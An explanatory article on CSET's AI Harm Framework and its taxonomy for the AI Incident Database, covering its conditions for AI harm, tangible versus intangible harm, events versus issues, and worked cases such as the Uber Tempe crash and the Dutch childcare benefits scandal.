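# CSET's AI Harm Framework: how it defines and classifies harm from AI

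## Why CSET wrote the framework

The AI Harm Framework is a scheme for identifying and classifying harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published it in July 2023 in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. Under the framework, an AI harm occurs when the behavior of an AI system is directly linked to harm, or a reasonable chance of harm, to a person, group, organization, place or thing. Hoffmann and Frase wrote the framework for people who collect reports of AI going wrong and want to count and compare them. It grew out of CSET's work on one public collection of such reports.

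### The AI Incident Database

That collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, opened it in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that exists for this purpose, now runs it. The database follows the example of aviation, where investigators log accidents so that engineers do not repeat them. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* (2021) highlights two early cases, one in which a passport photo checker told Asian people their eyes were closed and one in which a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian.

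The editors' current manual, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), defines an AI incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated". The manual says "alleged" because editors record what public sources allege without ruling on who is right. An event is a "near harm" if some luck or outside help prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. To decide whether an AI system is "implicated", editors ask, roughly, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI program leaks employee data through ordinary bad access controls, the leak falls outside the database because no AI component caused it.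 Editors classify hazards that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues".

Anyone may submit a report, and a human editor reviews it, but 123 named people sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions counted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts, and most contributors send in stories they happen to come across. The archive therefore leans toward incidents that get press coverage, mainly in English.

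Several reports can describe one incident, so the database has separate totals for reports and incidents. In June 2023, just before the framework appeared, it held more than 2,500 reports on more than 540 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the spring of 2026. Editors created 148 incident numbers between May and July, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of those months (2026), and by mid-November the highest incident number on its home page was 1828. The actual number of incidents is probably a little lower, since editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

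### What a taxonomy adds

An archive of news reports is good for finding out whether something has happened before, if you know what to search for. It is much worse at showing what share of incidents injured anyone, or which groups were harmed. Somebody has to read about every incident and record the same facts about each in the same fields to show that. This work is called annotation, and the AIID calls a set of fields and their definitions a taxonomy. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, including Frase, argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as its metadata.

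CSET supplied the database's first taxonomy. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced it on July 8, 2021, and credits Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET among the taxonomy's creators, along with a changing group of Georgetown students who filled in the fields. The taxonomy covered every incident then in the database, and 100 of its annotations are still available there.

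The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page still lists the fields of this first edition. Annotators recorded the type of harm, the developer, the economic sector, how independently the system acted, whether anyone died, and whether the harm fell unevenly by race, sex or some other trait. They also rated severity on a scale from "negligible" (a minor inconvenience, easily put right) to "critical" (many people killed or almost killed, or serious disruption on a national or global scale). Of the 100 incidents, they rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not settle on a rating for 16. The 2023 framework has no severity scale, because Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a later version.

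The first edition did produce findings that were not apparent from the news reports themselves. According to the database's own summary in late 2021, only 24 percent of incidents concerned physical health and safety, the kind of harm that laboratory tests and product certification are meant to catch. Harm to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half. Among cases where harm fell unevenly, 30 percent involved differences by race and 19 percent by sex. These figures cover only the hundred or so cases that contributors happened to submit, so they are weak evidence of how common each harm is in the world.

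One field, which asked whether harm had occurred or been narrowly avoided, worked badly. Annotators answered "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44. The "unclear" answers left a large gap in a database of harms. The distinction between harm that happened and harm that could have happened became one of the main divisions of the 2023 framework.

### Two databases, two totals

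The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) gathered material similar to the AIID's. By 2023 both showed a steep rise in incidents, but their totals were far apart. Hoffmann and Frase thought this was probably because the two projects had different ideas of what an AI harm is and collected reports in different ways. They worried that analysts working from different databases could arrive at different policy recommendations and be unable to trace the disagreement to its source.

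They offered this as a probable explanation and did not test it, but later comparisons support it. On May 5, 2024, as Agarwal and Nene found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AIID 657. AIAAIC takes in controversies as well as harms. Its entries include Adobe's training of an image generator on competitors' images, and scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Whether either is an "AI incident" depends on whose definition one uses. The records themselves fit together poorly too. Agarwal and Nene could match only six fields across the two databases: the identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AIID named the harmed parties and AIAAIC did not, while AIAAIC recorded sector and country and the AIID did not. (The CSET taxonomy does have a field for sector, so annotation fills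 that gap for the incidents it reaches.)

A third source has made the spread much wider. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around November 10, 2026, roughly ten times the AIID's numbering, and about 19,660 by early December. Mengesha and colleagues explain much of the difference. When they looked, more than a third of the OECD's entries were hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor also groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later may enter as a new event, whereas an AIID editor would attach the later article to the existing incident.

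Definitions explain only part of this gap. Even if every database defined harm the same way, the four-day window would still split single events into several, and the AIID would still depend on what its contributors happen to read. A common framework can address the disagreement about what harm is, but it can at most get users to document their collection methods, as Hoffmann and Frase ask them to do.

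The totals matter because people quote them. For example, Booth (2026) reported in TIME, using AIID data, that AI-related incidents had risen 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024. But a count can rise because AI does more harm per use, because people use it more, or because they report incidents more often, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts don't separate these causes.

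### From annotation to framework

CSET's team spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents, and used the hard cases to work out what an AI harm has to contain and to tighten the definitions. They also consulted the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), MITRE (the nonprofit behind the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities), the Responsible AI Collaborative, and ORCAA (a firm that audits algorithms), and matched these organizations' terms where they could. Hoffmann and Frase describe a constant tension between including enough detail to capture what made each incident particular and keeping categories broad enough that similar incidents could be counted together.

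In July 2023, CSET published a general framework and one worked application of it. The framework isn't tied to a particular database, and Hoffmann and Frase deliberately left it incomplete. An AI harm must involve an AI system, but they leave it to the user to define AI. The CSET taxonomy is the version they completed for the AIID, with a definition of AI, boundaries for each category of harm, and a guide for annotators. The AIID hosts it under the label CSETv1, and the 2021 edition is CSETv0.

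Later writers often confuse the framework with the CSET taxonomy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AIID uses the framework itself under the CSETv1 label. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) treats the whole database as an apparent adaptation of the framework, though the database is almost three years older. The distinction matters for criticism of either. For instance, the framework suggests tracking harms to privacy, but privacy is not one of the three kinds of intangible harm that the CSET taxonomy singles out. Anyone who objects to that is disagreeing with CSET's choices for one database, and can include privacy in their own version.

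### Adapting the framework

Hoffmann and Frase call such a version a "customization" and set out six steps for making one.

1. Study the data source, including its gaps, and decide what to find out from it. CSET wanted details of harms in the AIID that would help people identify, track and reduce risks.
2. Define the terms. These are the entity that can suffer harm, the AI system, the direct link between them, harm that happened and harm that could have, every category of harm, and any extra facts to record.
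3. Change the structure to suit. Users may add, combine or remove categories and levels. A vehicle depot that uses AI to schedule repairs might want to count lost time as a tangible harm.
4. Write everything down, with examples of ordinary and borderline cases.
5. Try the new version on a representative set of incidents, and repair the definitions that cause trouble.
6. Repeat.

The fifth step is slow. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising the CSET taxonomy's definitions, examples and procedures reduced disagreement among annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

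The second and third steps seem to conflict with the aim of producing comparable data. Two organizations could follow CSET's whole procedure and still define AI, entity and every harm category differently. Their totals might then be no easier to compare than those of the AIID and AIAAIC were in 2023.

Hoffmann and Frase's answer relies on the fourth step. Every adaptation starts from the same elements: the conditions for an AI harm, the split between tangible and intangible harm, and the split between harm that occurred and harm that might have occurred. If each organization documents which elements it kept, which it dropped and how it defined those it kept, an outsider can map one adaptation onto another, or both onto the shared elements, to see where they agree. Hoffmann and Frase also urge users to borrow established definitions where these exist, and to state their rule for separating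 AI from ordinary software. With this documentation, users can tell which parts of two datasets they can safely compare, though the datasets as a whole may not be comparable.

Knowing where two datasets differ is not always enough to reconcile them. Suppose one organization counts rule-based scoring software as AI and another counts only generative models. Their documentation would reveal the mismatch, but to compare the totals, someone would have to remove the rule-based cases from the first dataset, which is possible only if the first organization recorded what kind of system each incident involved. Nobody can expand the second dataset to match the first, because its owners never collected the missing cases. The comparison is limited to the kinds of systems that both datasets cover. Even the framework's common core can change. CSET itself dropped the distinction between actual and potential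 harm for intangible harms, because AIID reports rarely contained enough detail to apply it. Another user can easily handle that difference by merging the two levels before comparing, but it shows that the common core is only a starting point.

The mapping also relies more on people than on software. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) judges the CSET taxonomy's schema fine-grained but not formal. It rates the AI Vulnerability Database, a catalog of weaknesses in AI systems, as more interoperable because that database's taxonomy comes in a standard machine-readable format.

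Still, a single fixed definition would help only if people adopted it, and Hoffmann and Frase doubt that people would agree on one, since ideas of harm vary with local law, social norms and experience. The AIID takes a similar view. Its *List of taxonomies* includes three, from CSET, a project on the technical causes of failure, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it leaves responsibility for each with its contributors. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist without much damage because each addresses a different question about the same incidents. Competing definitions of an incident cause friction, since a definition determines what people must report and who is liable. By that reasoning, the freedom to choose harm categories is a minor problem for the framework compared with the freedom to decide what counts as AI.

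The framework is useful only when separate databases start from the same basic structure. AIAAIC, one of the two databases whose totals prompted the complaint, developed its own harm taxonomy. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still found definitions and categories too inconsistent across the field to compare incidents properly.

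## The four conditions for an AI harm, and the kinds of harm

Hoffmann and Frase set four conditions for an AI harm, and a case has to meet all of them.

1. An entity experiences the harm. How much this rules out depends on how the user defines an entity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, for example, lists as harmed both Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving car killed, and "Pedestrians" in general. An organization that accepts only named entities would keep Herzberg and drop the general class.
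2. There is a harm event or a harm issue. Either harm happened or there was a reasonable chance of it. An odd output that could not plausibly hurt anyone or anything fails this condition.
3. The harm has a direct link to a consequence of the system's behavior. It is not enough for AI to be present.
4. The system is an AI system. Harm from ordinary software or machinery does not count, however serious it is. CSET's own definition for the AIID leaves out fixed rules and statistical formulas.

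The direct link is the hardest condition to apply. In an explainer for policymakers, CSET gives the example of a child who runs up an expensive call by dialing a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant. The assistant played no part in the call, so there is no AI harm. A hiring tool that discriminates because it uses applicants' names to decide whom to recommend does meet the condition.

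The explainer is less consistent about harm to AI systems, which it lists as a category of AI harm. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car's AI and crashes the car into a building, the AI is both a harmed entity and a cause of harm. But if the hacker only damages the AI, the AI's own behavior causes no harm, so the case should not count as AI harm.

### Two crashes

On December 19, 2017, a driverless train on a new Delhi Metro line rolled back down a ramp and hit a depot wall. No one was hurt. Business Standard's *Driverless metro train rams into wall during trial run* (2017) reports the metro corporation's explanation that staff disable a train's brakes when it enters the workshop and should have tested them before this one left. Apparently neither they nor the person who then took charge of the train did so. People move trains manually inside the workshop area, without the signaling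 system.

Three of the conditions hold here: something was harmed (a wall), the damage actually occurred, and the train had an AI system. But the AI was not moving the train, so Hoffmann and Frase conclude that the crash was not an AI harm. That conclusion depends on a same-day account from the train's operator, which had good reason to clear its automation of blame days before the line opened. The crash is still in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 31*, where annotators using CSET's 2021 taxonomy called it a near miss even though it damaged the wall. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, not every incident in the database meets CSET's definition of AI harm.

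The Uber crash that killed Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, does meet it. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the car's AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognized her late. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was traveling at 45 miles per hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and to rely on the human operator. The operator was looking down toward her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

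The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors: Uber's weak safety practices, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. These findings are consistent with CSET's classification, because a direct link requires only that the AI's behavior made a difference. Several things can each make a difference to the same death, so CSET's annotations are a poor guide to blame. At 45 miles per hour a car covers about 110 meters in 5.6 seconds, which is ample room to stop on a dry road. Either a system that recognized Herzberg and braked or an attentive operator could have saved her.

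The AI also does not have to malfunction. Someone can use a working AI tool to make pornographic images of a real person without consent, which harms that person. Hoffmann and Frase count this as an AI harm through misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) instead classifies "nudify" apps as harm by design, because their developers intend the harm as much as their users do. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an image came from a misused general model or from one built for the purpose. The AI is directly linked to the harm in both cases, so annotators can record the harm without knowing which kind of model was used.

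### What would have happened otherwise

For the direct link, Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have happened if the AI had been absent or had acted differently. These two counterfactual tests can give opposite answers.

The day after the Tempe crash, as Jenkins (2018) reported in Fortune, the city's police chief said that the collision would have been hard to avoid in any mode, autonomous or human-driven, because Herzberg came out of the shadows. If the chief was right, Herzberg would still have died with an ordinary driver in place of the AI, but she would have lived if the AI had recognized her in time. The crash is then an AI harm if the test is whether better performance by the AI would have prevented it, but not if the test is whether removing the AI would have. The NTSB's findings count against the chief's claim, since blaming a distracted operator makes little sense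 if an attentive one could have done nothing. But the two tests can still give different answers in other cases.

Some harms that involve AI might have happened without it. In 2019, for example, criminals used a deepfake to cheat a British firm out of €220,000, a case CSET also uses. Criminals cheat firms with ordinary phone calls and emails too, and if this gang would have done so anyway, the firm might still have lost its money. Similarly, a biased hiring tool may reject the same people a biased recruiter would have rejected.

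Hoffmann and Frase do not specify what should take the AI's place in the comparison, whether a person, older software or nothing at all. The most workable reading is to ask about the particular harm that occurred. A theft carried out through a deepfake and an applicant's loss caused by a tool's recommendation are then both AI harms, even if a person could have done the same. CSET's instructions to annotators somewhat support this reading, since the field definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page mentions only different behavior by the technology, not its removal. The definition is also less strict than the 2023 paper. Annotators answer "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, and "maybe" if the link is unclear.

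On this reading, the totals count harms in which AI played a part, not the harm that AI has added to the world. If self-driving cars killed half as many people per mile as human drivers, each death in which the car's behavior mattered would still count as a new AI harm, and the lives saved would not be recorded. To find out whether AI makes roads more dangerous, an analyst would need the accident rate without AI, which no collection of AI incidents contains.

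Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase, raise a more basic objection. What would have happened if an AI system had behaved differently may be unknowable, because nobody can observe it. They distinguish this from information merely unavailable to outsiders, such as technical details a company keeps to itself. Logs may never have captured the relevant facts, or somebody may have destroyed the logs, and in either case even a law requiring companies to report will not recover those facts.

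They reply that people should report incidents anyway, as they do in aviation and cybersecurity, and should record how certain they are. Another of the AIID's taxonomies, on the technical causes of failure, marks each cause as known or potential. This policy is reasonable, but the comparison with aviation overstates the available evidence a little. At Tempe, investigators had the car's speed, its steering data and video of the operator's eyes, whereas the AIID's editors usually have a few news stories. With so little evidence, the right answer will often be "maybe", which leaves the boundary between AI harm and other harm unclear.

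Some harms hardly fit the conditions because they do not occur as separate incidents. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to viewers who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though political debate may have been. The framework allows a group to be an entity, so it doesn't exclude such a case outright, but a direct link is much harder to show for the public than for an individual.

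### Tangible and intangible harm

Once a case meets the conditions, Hoffmann and Frase sort the harm into one of two kinds. They suggest categories within each.

| | Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Material harm that a third party can observe, verify afterward and judge with certainty | Harm that people usually cannot observe directly, although they may see its cause and its effects |
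| Suggested categories | Harm to physical health or safety; financial loss; damage to property, infrastructure or the environment; other | Detrimental content; bias and differential treatment; violation of human or civil rights; harm to democratic norms; infringement of privacy; other |
| Examples | A broken arm, a damaged car, lost income | Distress, a damaged reputation, stolen intellectual property, lost trust |

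CSET's AI Harm Framework illustrates intangible harm with a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child didn't cry or nobody else was there. The harm is also hard to verify afterward, unlike a broken arm, which shows up on an X-ray.

A single harm is either tangible or intangible, never both, but one incident can include both kinds. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and drove many into debt. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Annotators would record two harms, a tangible one for the financial loss and an intangible one for the differential treatment. A harm of one kind can also lead to a harm of the other,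 as when psychological harm leads to medical bills or stolen intellectual property leads to a lawsuit and damages. The medical bills then count as a separate, tangible harm, and the distress remains intangible. Even a broken arm can involve both kinds, since pain and suffering are on the intangible list.

Detrimental content, such as misinformation, hate speech and scam emails, fits this scheme awkwardly. The framework lists it as a kind of harm. But according to CSET's field definition in the AI Incident Database, such content "in itself is often not harmful", though it can lead to injury, damage or loss. That makes it sound more like a cause of harm than a harm, so an annotator who records a scam email and the stolen money as two harms may be counting the same harm twice.

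Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. Ideas of libel, for example, vary so much between countries that people look for the most favorable place to sue. Separating the two kinds lets organizations share reliable data on injuries and losses while they still disagree about intangible harm.

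CSET's example of a disputed case is a Scottish football match. In October 2020 Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United while Covid rules kept fans out of the stadium, and an automated camera filmed the game for viewers at home. The camera was supposed to follow the ball but kept following an official's bald head. Some people would call this only a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the official suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm.

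The case is also a problem for tangible harm, which is harder to agree on when the complaint is a poor broadcast than when somebody has broken an arm. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* reports that some viewers had paid £10 and that the broadcast missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. It is unclear whether part of that £10 counts as a financial loss. One fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league spoke of "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 80* lists the livestream viewers as harmed, but CSET's annotation records no intangible harm of the kinds CSET tracks.

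The framework does not rank tangible harm above intangible harm, but sorting harms by how easily people can agree on them can still make intangible harms look less important. It classes a scratched bumper as tangible and deepfake pornography as intangible. Hoffmann and Frase recommend tangible harm data as less noisy and easier to analyze. Analysts prefer cleaner data, so they record intangible harms in less detail, as CSET did when it stopped separating actual from potential intangible harm in the AIID. MIT's later *AI Incident Tracker* took its first ten harm categories from CSET's taxonomy and had to add psychological harm. Putting all harms in a single list would not solve the problem, because disputes about distress would then make the injury figures less reliable too. The split helps readers judge how far to trust a number, but not how much a harm matters, and the framework has no severity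 scale or other means of judging that.

### Events, near misses and issues

The other main division is between harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, and harm issues, in which it did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent and only luck or some unusual intervention prevented it. Hoffmann and Frase explain the difference with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle.

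- The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian. This is a harm event.
- The car runs the light and the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. This is a near miss.
- The car runs the light at an empty intersection. This is a harm issue but not a near miss, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone another day.

Uber had a real near miss in 2016, when one of its cars went through a red light while driving itself and almost struck another car. A harm issue can exist without a near miss. For example, snow degrades the sensor data and the model outputs that automated cars use to find lanes and obstacles, and that known weakness is itself a harm issue. Recording issues is meant to let developers fix faults before anyone is harmed, while events show whether existing precautions work.

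Since a harm issue satisfies the second condition, an "AI harm" may have hurt no one. The car running a red light at an empty intersection is an AI harm in CSET's sense, though most people wouldn't call it one. It is also hard to see who "experienced" anything there, as the first condition requires. The CSET explainer suggests an answer for what it calls probable harms, where the entities are those currently at risk from a system in use. In the red-light example, that would be whoever uses the road. Anyone who quotes a total of AI harms should therefore say whether it includes harm issues.

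The framework puts no number on "reasonable probability", so it is less clear how remote a possibility can be and still count. CSET's explainer adds implied and speculative harms to those in the 2023 paper. Its example of implied harm comes from a 2020 study in which researchers trained an AI on common X-ray datasets and found that it underdiagnosed some groups of patients. They did not test any system in clinical use, but hospitals' systems trained on similar data could well have the same fault. Its example of speculative harm is an American AI that launches nuclear weapons by accident. The explainer calls this an AI harm too, but it fails the framework's conditions because no such system exists and nobody is exposed to it.

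CSET's terms also differ from the AIID's. CSET classifies a near miss as a type of issue, while the AIID's editors classify it as an incident. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's "issue" with the OECD's "hazard", a term more common in product safety.

### The AIAAIC taxonomy

The incident repository AIAAIC published its own harm taxonomy in 2024. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* sorts harms into nine types, without separating tangible from intangible harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These types contain 69 more specific harms, and annotators can assign as many as apply to an incident. They can classify deepfake pornography directly as psychological and reputational harm. With CSET's suggested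 list, they would have to choose a category such as detrimental content or privacy, or add their own. The taxonomy's comparison table shows CSET's framework as not covering psychological or reputational harm. This is accurate for the suggested list but slightly unfair to the framework, since Hoffmann and Frase name both as categories that users could add.

AIAAIC's annotators also label each harm "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to happen. This distinction is easier to apply than CSET's because annotators only need to read the sources, but they can't label a harm "actual" if reporters missed it. AIAAIC has no separate label for a near miss, so the pedestrian who jumps clear and the empty intersection would both be potential harms.

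Like CSET, the AIAAIC group had trouble with disagreement, but it handled the problem differently. Between February and April 2024, its members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, measured how much they agreed, and rewrote the definitions they disagreed on. They had not yet tested the taxonomy with anyone outside the group.

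## How CSET classified incidents in the AI Incident Database

To apply the framework to the AIID, CSET had to decide questions that the framework leaves open, starting with what counts as AI. For this purpose, Hoffmann and Frase define AI as the ability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence, such as reasoning or producing coherent language. This definition includes machine learning but excludes statistical formulas, fixed rules, algorithms derived from theory, and traditional automation.

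Hoffmann and Frase's example of a case that does not qualify as AI harm is an equation that doctors used for decades to estimate kidney function. The equation included a multiplier for race, and a 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system showed that it underestimated the risk to African American patients. Hoffmann and Frase think it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. They accept that the equation has a direct link to harm, and the AIID has an entry for it. But the equation is a formula that does not learn, so the case is not an AI harm under the CSET taxonomy.

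This rule sorts cases by how the software works, regardless of its effect on people. If a hospital replaced the equation with a machine learning model that had learned the same adjustment from old records, patients would be no better off, but CSET would record an AI harm. The boundary is reasonable for a study of newer technology, but too narrow for anyone who wants to know how much harm automated decisions cause in medicine. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that people who study algorithms in general include rules and statistics in their own versions of the framework.

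The rule is also hard to apply to news stories, which rarely explain how a system works. According to the AI Incident Database's field definitions, annotators should answer "maybe" when they cannot tell AI from an automated or rule-based system. The definitions also list "rules" as a possible entry for a system's methods.

### Entities and types of harm

For tangible harm, CSET kept the framework's categories and set low thresholds. Scraped skin counts as an injury, and so does a shortened life. Financial loss means being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, so it includes not receiving a benefit and having to repay money. Infrastructure is harmed if it becomes less effective, even if nothing breaks.

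Tangible harm must affect a specific entity that someone could in principle identify. Annotators do not need the entity's name, but they must have reason to think that someone could find it. For example, hospital patients who received a wrong cancer diagnosis from a faulty AI tool would qualify even if the hospital never named them.

For intangible harm, annotators need only be able to describe the affected group, either by a trait such as race or by something its members did, such as using Twitter. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's AdSense, which showed ads for criminal record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. Annotators can record that harm without finding anyone who lost a job because of an ad. The lower threshold suits discrimination and harmful content, which often affect whole groups, but counts of intangible harm therefore include cases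 with weaker evidence about who was harmed.

CSET tracks only three types of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic
- violations of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms

Hoffmann and Frase chose these types because they came up fairly often in the AIID, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess. Discrimination often violates civil rights too, but they made it its own type so they could study it separately. They left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions. A privacy violation may still count as a rights violation, since one of their examples of a describable group is the people whose pictures researchers extracted from image generators.

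CSET does not separate events from issues for any of the three, so a "yes" can mean harm or only a risk of harm. The field for differential treatment has a stricter rule, which allows annotators to answer "yes" only on clear evidence that discrimination occurred, never "based on expectation alone". The list of protected characteristics is broad and includes financial means, geography and ideology.

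### The annotation procedure

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. For tangible harm, the annotators worked through six steps.

1. They answered eight questions about the setting. These ask whether the system could affect physical objects, whether it belonged to the entertainment industry, whether the incident was only about a study of data, and whether anyone had deployed or sold the system. The other four ask whether this was a test, by developers or by users, in controlled or in operational conditions. The annotators then judged whether harm was to be expected in such a setting.
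2. They recorded whether tangible harm had occurred, had nearly occurred or could occur, ignoring for the moment whether AI had anything to do with it.
3. They recorded whether the incident involved an AI system.
4. They recorded whether the technology had a direct and clear link to the outcome.
5. They recorded whether there was an identifiable entity.
6. They weighed these answers together and chose a final level of AI tangible harm.

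They then followed similar steps for intangible harm, using the looser test for entities. Other fields include the place and date, the developer, whether the incident disproportionately affected a minor, and whether a human had to approve the system's output, could only override it, or had no part in it.

Separate judgments make a rejection easier to understand. The Delhi train, for example, would get a "yes" for damage and for the presence of AI but a "no" for the link between them. The need for the eight opening questions is less obvious, since none of them corresponds to one of the framework's four conditions. The AI Incident Database explains that the setting affects how likely harm is. For instance, a machine that moves objects can injure people, and a developer's test on a closed track exposes fewer people than a test on a public road. Two of the published definitions appear to contain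 a copying error. Under the definitions for developers' tests in operational conditions and users' tests in controlled conditions, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" if the conditions were controlled.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The AIID lists the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as incident 101. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority accused parents of fraud over small, honest mistakes, such as a missing signature on a contract with a childcare service. According to a Politico story in the database, the authority told Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children, in 2012 to repay her allowance going back to 2008.

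Most of the fields are easy to fill in. The authority had put its risk model into real use, where a mistake could cost a family its income. Parents lost benefits or had to repay them, which is financial loss. It is possible to identify them, too. An entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes software that helps officials assess more than 70,000 filings from parents who may be entitled to recognition as victims. (That is a number of filings, and not all of them need be valid.)

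It is less clear whether the model met CSET's definition of AI. Annotators noted that reports described it as a "self-learning black box algorithm", which would meet the definition. If it had been a fixed list of risk points, with extra points for a second nationality, it would not have qualified, for the same reason as the kidney equation, and CSET would have had to exclude a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. The annotators worked from public reports, so their decision depended on a phrase in the press.

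The link between the model and the harm is harder still to establish. Amnesty also blames harsh rules, ruthless recovery of benefits, and officials who did nothing when people raised the alarm. *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, includes an August 2013 warning from ministry officials that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The model helped pick out families for suspicion, while the recovery policy made the consequences so severe. A family's debt passes the counterfactual test if officials would have overlooked the family without the model, but not if they would have pursued it over a missing signature anyway. No one can sort thousands of families this way from news reports.

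The database's wording is looser than the 2023 paper's. It requires only that the harm "may not have occurred" had the model acted differently, which is clearly true of the scandal as a whole. Under the paper's "would not have occurred", the answer is "yes" for some families and unknown for others. As Paeth and colleagues point out, it is unclear when the authority introduced the algorithm, so nobody can assume that it had anything to do with Leysner's letter.

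Discrimination is better documented. Dachwitz's *Childcare benefits scandal* reports that the tax authority used nationality data in a discriminatory and unlawful way for years, and that the Dutch government accepted a €2.75 million fine for it. This is enough evidence to record both differential treatment and a violation of rights. The incident did not involve detrimental content.

The published parts of the annotation agree with this reading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* lists the sector as public administration and the basis of unequal harm as "nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status". The Japanese version of the page, *インシデント 101*, also includes the annotators' note, which mentions financial and intangible harm. Neither page shows how CSET answered the most difficult question, the one about the link.

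Annotators could perhaps have added financial means and race, which are both on CSET's list of bases. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the families mostly had low incomes and that the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities. Leaving out these two bases is defensible because nationality was the factor that the model demonstrably used.

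The fields barely capture some of the worst parts of the scandal. The numerical fields count deaths and injuries, so both counts would be zero, even though the authority wrongly accused 26,000 families, according to a Vice story in the database. No numerical field records how many people lost money or how much they lost. Paeth and colleagues add that many children went into foster care, which the CSET taxonomy can record only indirectly, for example as a violation of rights. CSET asks for the earliest occurrence, but the database dates the incident to September 2018. Journalists exposed the system that year, six years after Leysner's letter.

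### Results

The AIID publishes charts that compare all the incidents CSET annotated with those that met CSET's definition of AI harm. The table shows the share of annotated incidents that met the definition in the larger sectors and for the most common bases of differential treatment.

| | All annotated incidents | Met CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | | | |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
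| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| **Basis of differential treatment** | | | |
| Race | 43 | 37 | 86% |
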